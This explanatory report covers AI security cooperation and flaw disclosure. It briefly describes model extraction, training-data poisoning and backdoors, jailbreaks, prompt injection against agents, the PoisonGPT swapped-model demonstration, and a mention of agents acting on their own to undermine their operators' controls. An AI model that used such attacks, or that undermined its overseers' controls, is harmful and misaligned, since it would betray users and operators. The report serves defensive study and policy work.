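# Joint work by companies, governments and researchers on AI security, and the role of transparency in it

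## What AI security covers, who works on it together, and what transparency means

AI security means protecting AI models, their data, their safeguards and the software around them from theft, tampering and misuse by attackers. Most of its procedures come from ordinary computer security, including those for disclosing flaws. AI companies, software firms, governments, independent researchers and volunteer programmers each do part of the work. Much of their joint work is sharing information with one another, and they often disagree about how widely to share it.

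In AI security, transparency means telling others about flaws, incidents or security practices. The term is too vague to use without saying who is told what, and when. A company can be transparent with a government but not with its customers, for example by telling the government about a break-in within a day and its customers a year later.

### What there is to protect

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called model weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a huge amount of text, images or code. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent or controls. The simplest attack is to break into the company's storage and steal the weights. Model extraction is slower but doesn't require a break-in. The attacker sends a very large number of questions to the public service and trains an imitation on the answers.

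Attackers can poison training data by planting doctored pages where a developer is likely to collect them. The model then learns something false, or learns to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears (a backdoor). In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies, lists poisoning, backdoors and model extraction among the deliberate attacks on AI, along with membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data).

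Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, or to stop outsiders from using it against its user. The typical attack on them is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction.

An AI model runs within ordinary software, and increasingly the whole system is an agent, in which the model can read mail, run programs or buy things. Agents are prone to prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them when it reads the page during a task. In spring 2026 the security agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on agents. According to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026), the agencies listed risks of privilege (roughly, how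 much access an agent has), design, behaviour, structure and accountability.

Some AI failures are not security matters, such as a model giving bad medical advice without an attacker involved. Agents have made this distinction harder to draw. In October 2026, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases where an agent, during training or testing, acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices draw on established methods for handling cyberattacks, even though the agent is the developer's own system and not an outside intruder.

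### Two jobs under one name

People also use "AI security" to mean using AI to secure other software, for example by having a model search a web browser's source code for mistakes. This is different from securing an AI system itself, such as by guarding a model's weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for industry and government, covers both in its draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In announcing the draft, NIST also named a third task, thwarting attacks that others carry out with AI.

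In practice these jobs overlap. AI companies run their models on the same operating systems and open-source libraries as everyone else, so a flaw in that software can give an intruder access to the model weights. A model that is good at finding flaws is also worth stealing for that reason alone. By November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities that year, more than double the total for 2025. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* attributes the surge to AI. Some of these vulnerabilities are zero-days, flaws that somebody knows about or uses before the maker has a fix.

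### Who does the work

Two US agencies come up often: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian government and industry defend themselves, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which does both electronic espionage and defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does similar defensive work. Both countries also have newer public bodies that test AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and NIST houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that the Trump administration refers to AI in general as "super intelligence", which explains the center's name. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

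| Party | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | How they trained and guard a model; what people ask of it on their own service | Sight of customers' systems, and of attacks on rivals |
| Cloud and software firms | Which machines run which versions; odd traffic across many customers | The inner workings of models they merely host |
| Government security agencies | Intelligence on hostile states and criminal groups | Routine access to companies' models and code |
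| AI testing institutes | How different companies' models stand up to similar tests | Any access beyond what developers grant |
| Outside researchers | New methods of attack, and no product of their own to defend | Inside knowledge, and often legal cover |
| Open-source maintainers | Their own code, in detail | Time, money and staff |

These parties need each other partly because the same flaw can affect many products. In October 2026 Hackaday, a technology site, described a 16-year-old bug in TianoCore EDK II, open-source code that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Nearly every maker of such start-up software builds on this code, so the bug reached products from AMI, Insyde, Phoenix and Microsoft. The parties had planned to keep it private until January, but AMI posted its fix publicly, which left the others little choice but to disclose the bug early. AI models have a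 similar weakness. Developers train them in similar ways, so a jailbreak written for one can work on another.

The other reason is that an attack leaves traces in several places. If a gang uses a chatbot to write a deceptive email, rents a cloud server to send it, and breaks into a hospital's systems, the chatbot's developer has the requests, the cloud firm has the traffic records, the hospital can see the damage, and a government agency may have identified the gang. None of them can reconstruct the attack alone. MeriTalk reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026, attended by more than 400 people, asked for much the same things: a view into deployed systems, clear responsibilities across suppliers, and evidence that responders can use.

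### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Someone who finds a flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, written by staff of CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, summarises the process as two questions. Everyone involved keeps asking what they should do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what and when, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

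Suppose a researcher is testing an open-source library that several AI assistants use to open PDF files, and finds that a malformed file makes the library run commands of the sender's choosing. She looks for the project's vulnerability disclosure policy, the public document that sets out which tests the project allows and where to send a report. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA, the NSA and their Japanese, Dutch and British partners recommend that such a policy include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. In the agencies' sample wording, the supplier also promises that if a third party sues the researcher, it will make known that it authorised her work. In return, she does only what is needed to confirm the flaw and copies no data.

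She sends a private report with a summary and a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. The agencies suggest a reply within a set time, such as two to three business days. If nobody replies, she can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA. When many people report at once, a central clearinghouse can receive the reports, check them, remove duplicates and pass them on. The maintainers reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and start fixing it.

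An embargo now begins, during which everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret. The maintainers would like to tell the AI companies that use the library, so that each can prepare an update. But CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with each additional party and each additional week. Waiting is also risky because, as CISA and its partners point out, an attacker may independently find the same flaw in the meantime.

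The researcher checks the finished fix, and the maintainers search their code for other mistakes of the same type. The flaw then gets an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public system that gives each known software flaw one identifier, so that a hospital, a scanner vendor and a government can tell they mean the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers, and software makers can apply to become one. On the agreed day, the maintainers release the fix with an advisory. A good advisory lists the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, the remedies and the CVE number, and it credits the researcher if she wishes. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency, vendor and reporter all publish at the same time. Some vendors prefer a silent fix, which repairs the flaw without mentioning it, but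 customers who don't know why an update matters are much less likely to install it.

Users remain at risk after a fix is published until they install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. This comparison used to take experienced people days. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand did it in 30 minutes with help from a language model, for patches to React, a widely used web framework.

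Whoever finds a flaw decides how long its maker has to fix it before the details are published, and the customary 90 days is falling out of use. Google's Project Zero, the research team that popularised that period, now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. It will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). For flaws that its models find and it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI instead left its timelines open-ended in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), on the ground that maintainers might need longer as models found more complex bugs.

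Both shorter schedules are based on the observation that a secret flaw no longer stays secret for long. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026, the shop told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Project Zero and Anthropic still differ over severity. Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines, because severe bugs are no easier for attackers to find than mild ones. Vendors have objected that a harsh deadline could push them to fix bugs reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by others. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher quoted by ITPro, expects maintainers to burn out and quit. There is a separate dispute, with its own evidence, over whether publishing flaws makes anyone safer.

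### Labels for who may know

During an embargo people need a quick way to mark how far a message may go. They use the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender picks a label, and a recipient who wants to pass the message on more widely must ask the sender first. These are the meanings in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*:

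- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people present.
- TLP:AMBER allows recipients to tell others in their own organisation and its clients, if those people need to know. TLP:AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, by default the cybersecurity community, but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

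In the PDF case, the first report to the maintainers might be labelled RED, and the advance notice to the AI companies AMBER, so that the companies can protect their customers. The final advisory is CLEAR. The labels have no legal force and work only if everybody respects them. Hackaday counted at least two broken embargoes in one week of October 2026.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

So far the flaw has harmed nobody, but suppose an attacker uses it to break into an AI company. Incident response is the work the company's engineers do to shut the attacker out, change the stolen passwords and restore the damaged systems. Incident reporting is the formal notice the company sends to a government authority, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which the company tells other AI companies what the malicious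 file looked like and they tell it what they have been seeing.

The distinction comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading AI companies exchange such information privately. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum argues that mixing the three is harmful. Companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report, and trivial notices will overwhelm officials if the law defines an "incident" too broadly. The Forum also argues that a duty to report doesn't provide the staff to act on the reports. These points are sensible, but the Forum's members would have to file the reports and would gain from narrow duties.

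Response is the oldest of the three practices, and AI complicates it too. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in an abstract for the May workshop at NIST (2026), argued that every phase of the standard method needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. NIST now plans to revise that method. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering one part for cyberattacks on AI systems and possibly another for misuse and malfunction.

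### Four audiences, and three things to be open about

Anyone who holds information about a flaw or an attack can tell the affected party, a closed group of companies or experts, a government, or the public. The affected party is whoever must fix the product or has suffered the attack, and it can make repairs. A closed group can prepare defences. A government can warn hospitals and power companies, though some governments also collect unfixed flaws for spying. Telling the public reaches users who need the update, but also attackers who want to strike before those users install it.

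After two months of work on serious flaws in PHP, the language behind tens of millions of web applications, OpenAI has proposed an order for disclosing software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), the maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix. They then tell selected organisations, followed by governments and then a wider circle of distributors and operators. Public guidance follows the patch. Early access depends on an organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret, and maintainers make the final decision.

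The PHP case also exposed the weak point of any such order. The public was supposed to get 18 hours' notice of the patch, but somebody accidentally released a demonstration video, and others used AI to work out the flaw from it. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. Early access also raises a question of fairness. Hackaday recalls that a handful of companies got advance word of the Heartbleed flaw in 2014 and advertised that they were already safe, while the makers of Linux distributions were caught unprepared.

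What people disclose matters as much as whom they tell. Details of a flaw help attackers most before users have installed the fix, so the debate about disclosing flaws is mainly about timing. An account of an incident can teach other companies how an attacker got in, but it may embarrass the victim, expose its customers or invite lawsuits, and these risks remain after the flaw is fixed. Companies can also disclose their security practices, such as who can access the weights, which tests a model must pass before release, and how quickly they can cut off an intruder. They can describe these practices in general terms without revealing their defences in detail. A customer who wants to know who could copy the weights today has to ask about these practices, because a list of repaired flaws will not include that information.

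## Does publishing flaws make systems safer? The arguments and the evidence

Publishing a flaw helps defenders repair it but also helps attackers exploit it. Whether it makes anyone safer depends mostly on how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway, how much faster the developer fixes it once the public knows, and how long users take to install the fix. Researchers have tried to measure these factors since the early 2000s, but almost always in ordinary software, so their results may not apply directly to AI models.

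### The arguments

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers shouldn't rely on a secret they can't replace. This is narrower than an argument for publishing everything, though people often cite it as one. An AI company that followed the principle would build its safeguards on the assumption that attackers know how those safeguards work. Model weights fit the principle badly, because the company has to keep them secret, yet a stolen copy goes on working whatever the company changes afterwards.

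Advocates of open-source software go further than Kerckhoffs. They argue that if anyone can read the code, more people will find and report mistakes. Opponents answer that attackers can read it too. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, showed that under certain assumptions the two effects cancel exactly. The proof starts from a known result about software testing, which assumes that a given bug remains undetected after t random tests with probability e^(−Et), where E is larger for bugs that are easier to trigger. In a big program with many bugs, the sum of these terms is close to K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. Reliability therefore grows slowly, since ten times as much testing still leaves a tenth of the failures.

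If hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find, an attacker's search slows down by a factor of λ. But the honest testers also worked without the code, so they did only 1/λ as much effective testing and left more bugs for the attacker to find, which cancels the slowdown. If λ is 5, a bug that used to take ten minutes to find now takes 50, but 10,000 hours of testing still produce a program that runs for about 10,000 hours between failures.

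The proof assumes that there are many independent bugs, and that people find them at random and fix them immediately. Anderson intended it as a guide to what matters in real cases, where at least one of these assumptions usually fails. IBM, for example, used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating systems when customers reported it for the eighth time. Bugs can also be related to one another. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took any interest in the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. One can read this to mean that obscurity protected the devices for two decades, or that nobody told the banks in all that time how weak the devices were.

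Neither side of that argument had asked whether looking for flaws was worth the effort at all. Eric Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagined a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers use the announcement against everyone who hasn't installed it. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, there is no cost. If an attacker does find it, there is a period of private attacks, costing C_priv, and then the same public phase as before. With p as the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected damage only if

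p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 80%, which is a high threshold for a flaw that nobody had noticed before. The condition is easier to meet for products that update themselves, as browsers now do, because C_pub is smaller when few users are left unprotected. Much also depends on whether different people tend to find the same bugs. When a critic on a mailing list insisted that they do, Rescorla replied that this was an open question and too few people had studied it.

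*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts cases into four types by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: weigh the two, and choose recipients carefully |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: it hardly matters | Military: keep it secret |

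Swire expected secrecy to do less for software than for military bases, because attackers can test most computer systems repeatedly and learn from each attempt. An enemy gets few chances to walk across a hidden minefield, but an attacker can probe a firewall or a copy of a popular program again and again with almost no effort. Disclosure helps most when a product has many outside users, its maker has no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to install a fix. A serious flaw in PHP fits that description, but publishing it also helps attackers a great deal. It therefore belongs in the information-sharing box, where the model is least useful as a guide.

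### Do flaws run out?

Each repair leaves attackers fewer flaws to find, but this helps little if the supply is practically endless, because the next attacker will find another. Rescorla used a public database of flaws to check whether the supply was running down in four systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant fall in the rate at which people found flaws as the product aged. Rescorla also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the code, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Rescorla concluded that the rate might well be constant. However, the samples were small (only 39 flaws for FreeBSD), so the analysis could easily have missed a modest decline.

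The database was also unreliable about when a flaw first appeared. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter of MIT Lincoln Laboratory avoided this problem by reading through the change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. They dated 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and a statistical model suggested that people had found about two thirds of them by the end. Half of the old flaws found took at least 2.6 years to find.

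Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure how much effort went into the search. They chose OpenBSD partly because a lack of improvement there would have been a bad sign for other software. The improvement they found is weaker evidence about vendors who take less care. But in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

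On balance, the evidence suggests that finding and fixing flaws depletes the supply of them, at least in software whose developers keep doing it. This supports finding and fixing flaws, but it supports publishing them only indirectly, because an unannounced fix removes a flaw from the code just as well.

### Attacks before and after publication

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured directly whether disclosing flaws leads to more attacks. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so nearly all traffic to them is suspect. Over nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003, they matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen flaws. They then compared the change in attacks on flaws that became public with the change for flaws that were still secret at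 the time.

Publishing a flaw without a patch was associated with 0.74 more attacks per machine per day, and releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public was associated with 0.48 fewer. When the patch and the announcement came together, attacks seemed to rise slightly, by 0.25 a day, but that increase could be due to chance. Attackers also appear to have learned from the patches, since the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a patch to study and 40 days after when there wasn't.

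These numbers are shaky. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. The figure of 0.74 is an average of eight comparisons, and the whole effect comes from the first three, all in January 2003. In the other five, the difference is close to zero or slightly negative. When Arora and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for fixed differences between flaws, the effect of publication shrank to about 0.11 attacks a day. Honeypots also miss attackers who target a particular company. It is reasonable to believe that publication attracts attacks, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to plan around.

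*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* later compared full disclosure, where the public gets all the details of a flaw, with limited disclosure. It found that the total number of attacks was the same, but that after full disclosure they started earlier and reached more of the potential targets. These effects were stronger in periods when people reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. If that pattern still holds, the large number of AI-found flaws in 2026 makes publishing full details more dangerous than it used to be.

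Keeping a flaw secret also carries a risk, because attackers may already be using it, and honeypots are poorly suited to detecting such attacks. *Before We Knew It*, a 2012 paper by Bilge and Dumitras of the security company Symantec, looked for attacks that happened before the flaw behind them became public. It used data from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share it, and found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. According to eWeek, the attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

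Both supporters and opponents of publishing flaws can cite this result, because secret flaws can do harm for most of a year without anyone noticing, while published ones attract many attackers. The two groups of attackers probably have different aims, since someone with a valuable secret flaw will use it sparingly on a few important targets. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of the damage. For an AI company worried about spies stealing its model weights, the period before disclosure may be more dangerous than the period after.

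### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Most defenders of publication argue that vendors would otherwise be slow to fix flaws, not that attackers ignore what is published. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested this argument with records from CERT/CC and a second public database. They found that vendors released patches sooner after early disclosure, and sooner still if CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw. In the version published in 2010, disclosure raised the chance of a patch on any given day by nearly two and a half times. In earlier theoretical work, Arora, Telang and Hao Xu concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication was the best policy. A deadline could put pressure on the vendor without giving attackers the details immediately.

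Pressure on a vendor to fix a flaw doesn't necessarily make its customers install the fix faster. Kenna Security, a company that sells software for managing flaws, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers exploited in 2019. When somebody published working attack code before the patch was out, attackers gained a 47-day head start on defenders, according to SC Media. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that early publication did not create a sense of urgency among companies. This is broadly consistent with the CERT/CC result if vendors hurry to write a patch and their customers then install it at the usual speed. It is also evidence against publishing attack code to frighten people into updating.

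Google's Project Zero has the longest record of using fixed disclosure deadlines. Between 2019 and 2021 it reported 376 flaws under its 90-day rule, and vendors had repaired 351 of them by early 2022. Repairs took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These figures come from the team itself, and there is no comparison group. Vendors were improving their update systems in those years anyway, and they pay attention to reports from Google that they may not give to those from an unknown student. Still, few vendors missed the deadline, which is evidence against the complaint that 90 days was unworkable.

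In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of partial disclosure. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the affected vendor and product, the date of the report, and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The maker of a shared component often has a fix ready long before the companies that build the component into their own products have adopted it. The policy addresses this delay by giving those companies early notice, so they know to ask about a fix. Attackers can also use the notice to decide where to look. This was of little help to them in 2025, when searching a large program still took an expert weeks, but it is more useful to attackers who can set an AI model to search the product overnight.

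### A worked example

The value of a deadline depends on how quickly attackers discover the flaw, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose attackers don't know of a flaw today but have a constant chance r of discovering it each day. The maker needs D days to release a fix. A day is "exposed" if attackers know of the flaw and there is no fix yet.

By day t, the chance that attackers have found the flaw is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this up over the D days gives the expected number of exposed days:

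D − (1 − e^(−rD)) / r

If the researcher publishes immediately, attackers know about the flaw from the start, so users are exposed until the fix is released. We assume that public pressure then gets the fix out in 30 days, and that a maker given a 45-day deadline takes all 45 days.

| Policy | Slow discovery (r = 0.01) | Fast discovery (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Private report, leisurely fix in 90 days | 31 exposed days | 70 |
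| Private report, 45-day deadline | 9 | 27 |
| Immediate publication, fix in 30 days | 30 | 30 |

If attackers are slow to discover the flaw, a private fix that takes 90 days leaves about as much exposure as immediate publication, and a 45-day deadline leaves far less than either. Halving the time cuts exposure by more than two thirds because it removes the later days, when attackers are most likely to have found the flaw. If attackers discover it quickly, the 90-day policy is by far the worst, and the 45-day deadline is only slightly better than immediate publication.

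Immediate publication becomes the better choice when a private fix would take longer than about 89 days with slow discovery, or about 48 with fast discovery. As discovery gets faster still, this limit approaches 30 days, the time the maker needs when working in public. So if AI speeds up discovery, deadlines should get shorter, and Project Zero and Anthropic have both moved in that direction. This does not mean researchers should publish every flaw immediately, because a maker who could fix the flaw privately in 30 days would leave only 4 exposed days with slow discovery and 14 with fast discovery. In this model, publication helps only by making the maker work faster.

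The result depends heavily on that last assumption. The CERT/CC data suggest that pressure speeds up patches, but not that it cuts the time from 90 days to 30. A volunteer maintainer with a full-time job may not be able to work any faster, in which case publication only adds days of exposure.

The calculation also treats all exposed days as equally harmful. If a day on which everybody knows the flaw is ten times as harmful as a day on which one gang knows it, immediate publication scores 300, and even the 90-day policy looks better at 70. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out that people can sometimes protect themselves by switching off the faulty feature before there is a fix. It also stops counting when the fix appears, although many users will not install it for weeks.

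Finally, attackers may already know about the flaw when the researcher finds it. If the chance of that is one in five, the 90-day figure for slow discovery rises from 31 to about 43, and immediate publication becomes clearly better than the slow private fix.

Nobody has a good estimate of r. In 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. That corresponds to an r of about 0.00016 a day. At that rate, a flaw kept private for 90 days while it is fixed would be exposed for less than one day on average. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a quarter of the flaws lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Logan Brown,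 whose company sells zero-days, told Motherboard that in his experience they last about a year. The people who built the collection presumably kept flaws that others would struggle to find, so RAND's estimate is probably low for ordinary bugs. It also predates AI tools. The online shop that received eleven reports of one flaw in six weeks faced a rate more than a thousand times higher.

### Deadlines and embargoes in 2026

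The security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches now came an average of seven days after the first exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This average can mislead, because a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months will push it up. It also leaves out the many flaws that attackers never exploit. But for the flaws they do exploit, it suggests that r often no longer matters, because the attacks begin before the patch is released. Each day sooner that the maker releases a patch then shortens the exposure by a day.

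Embargoes also carry a risk that the formula omits, which is that the secret can leak. If we add a 1% daily chance of a leak to slow discovery by attackers, exposure under the 90-day policy rises from 31 days to 48. In October 2026, around the time the PHP flaw leaked, somebody sent a batch of Linux kernel bugs to the public mailing list instead of the private security list. Hackaday describes an essay in which the security team at Akamai, a company that carries and filters web traffic, was angrier about what followed the PHP leak than about the leak itself. Vendors and researchers raced to reproduce the flaw and publish first. One published a reconstruction before there was a patch, and attack attempts began before most administrators knew they had anything to install.

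Akamai advises protecting customers first and waiting for the official advisory before publishing a blog post. That seems right, although Akamai is usually among the companies told about flaws early. The race also produced poor information. Even afterwards, researchers struggled to show a complete attack that worked in practice, so administrators had to respond when nobody could say how severe the flaw was.

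Long embargoes were fragile before AI. The one for Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, lasted six months but broke in January 2018, six days before it was due to end. The October leak of the flaw in the TianoCore start-up code is harder to fit to a single rule. Researchers had found similar bugs in the same networking code in 2024, and the automated testing that followed still missed this one. After 16 years, the chance that someone else would find it in any given month may have been small, so the plan to wait until January was defensible. But once AMI's public fix revealed the flaw, administrators could at least turn off network booting on machines that didn't need it.

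Some researchers now publish flaws without going through coordinated disclosure. Erica Windisch of Cyberdione Labs did this with a set of flaws in Tailscale, a tool for building private networks. Windisch argued that the systems were already vulnerable and that rapid awareness would speed up the fixes. Hackaday notes that users could protect themselves immediately by tightening access rules and disabling one feature. This makes the case for publishing much stronger than it would be if only the maker could do anything about the flaws.

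Several companies instead restrict who gets the flaw-finding models or the fixes. They argue that publication now helps attackers faster than it protects defenders. OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, calls this reasoning "not obviously wrong", but points out that fixes for shared software then go first to organisations that can pay. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model that finds flaws in bulk, raises the same issue. A hospital that isn't among those selected benefits only if it gets the fix before details of the flaw leak.

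### Does any of this apply to AI models?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers had borrowed the case for disclosure from computer security too readily. Disclosure works for software because a vendor can usually write a patch and send it to everyone. They proposed judging whether to disclose a piece of knowledge by whether attackers would have obtained it anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could find a solution and distribute it. For much AI research, solutions are hard to find and distribute. Voice cloning, for instance, exploits people's trust in familiar voices, which a software update cannot fix.

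Their main concern was research that others might misuse, but the point also applies to flaws in AI models. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages from its training data. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published. A filter can easily block that request, but the underlying weakness remains because the model has still memorised parts of its training data. A software patch normally removes the faulty code, whereas blocking one jailbreak often leaves many similar ones working.

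There are good replies to this. Most people use the leading AI models through the developer's own servers, so a new filter protects all those users at once. This avoids the slow installation of patches, which is the main source of C_pub in Rescorla's argument. Anyone with an account can also try thousands of phrasings in search of a jailbreak, and Swire expected secrecy to fail against this kind of easy, repeated attack. And when a weakness has no complete fix, users have more reason to know about it. A company that understands prompt injection, for example, can deny its agent access to the payroll system.

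These replies justify disclosing that a weakness exists better than they justify publishing the exact text of an attack. Users who learn that an agent obeys instructions hidden in web pages can act on that without a working example. If a jailbreak reliably extracts help with building a weapon, its exact wording is of little use to most people but very useful to the few who want to build one. The developer needs the wording, which is why private channels for reporting AI flaws matter. Other developers may need it too, since the same prompt may work on their models. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore seem right that the software rule doesn't carry over unchanged, but it fails mainly at the last step, when everybody gets the full technical details after the deadline. For AI models, those details may never become harmless.

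The evidence on software flaws is of little use in judging the release of a model's weights, which is a separate kind of openness. Publishing the weights gives people the whole system rather than knowledge of one weakness. Outside researchers can study the model closely and test attacks on it without anyone's permission, and users don't have to trust a company's account of its safeguards. But the developer can't recall the weights or force an update on the copies, and people can remove the safeguards with further training. Anderson's proof doesn't apply, because it assumes that somebody fixes each flaw as soon as it comes to light, and nobody can do that for every copy. The developer can repair every copy only before release, so the release date matters far more than any later disclosure deadline.

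## The Coalition for Secure AI and other openly shared tools and guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes free guidance and tools for protecting AI systems, and it drafts nearly all of them in public. It began in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a nonprofit that hosts standards projects. CoSAI lists 14 founding sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In its charter, CoSAI (2024) said that developers had to work from scattered, inconsistent guidelines, and promised shared methods that anyone could reuse. The charter covers threats such as model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection. It excludes content safety, including bias, misinformation and the use of AI to write malware.

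### Who pays, who votes and who can read

CoSAI's *Join Us* lists annual fees of $70,000 for Premier Sponsors, $2,600 to $31,500 for other companies, depending on how many people they employ, and $1,300 for academic bodies. CoSAI's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) names ten Premier Sponsors: EY, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. At the listed price, they contribute a total of $700,000 a year.

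Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), each sponsor, however much it pays, may appoint one voting member to the governing board, which approves official releases. The technical steering committee, a panel of experts that advises the board, also appoints one voting member. A volunteer whose employer isn't a sponsor can therefore vote on the board only as that committee's representative.

Four workstreams write CoSAI's papers, covering the software supply chain (where models, data and code come from), preparing defenders, risk governance, and agents. Anyone may comment on a draft or report a mistake on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People who want to contribute text or code, and their employers, must first sign a licence agreement. The rules also require public archives of discussions and public notes of each meeting's decisions. Attackers can read all of this too, so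 CoSAI is the wrong place to discuss an unfixed flaw or an attack in progress.

### How signing reveals a swapped model

CoSAI's work on model signing addresses the problem that nobody can tell by looking at a model's billions of numbers whether someone has changed a few of them. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer's name, EleutherAI. The edited model did almost as well as the original on a standard test.

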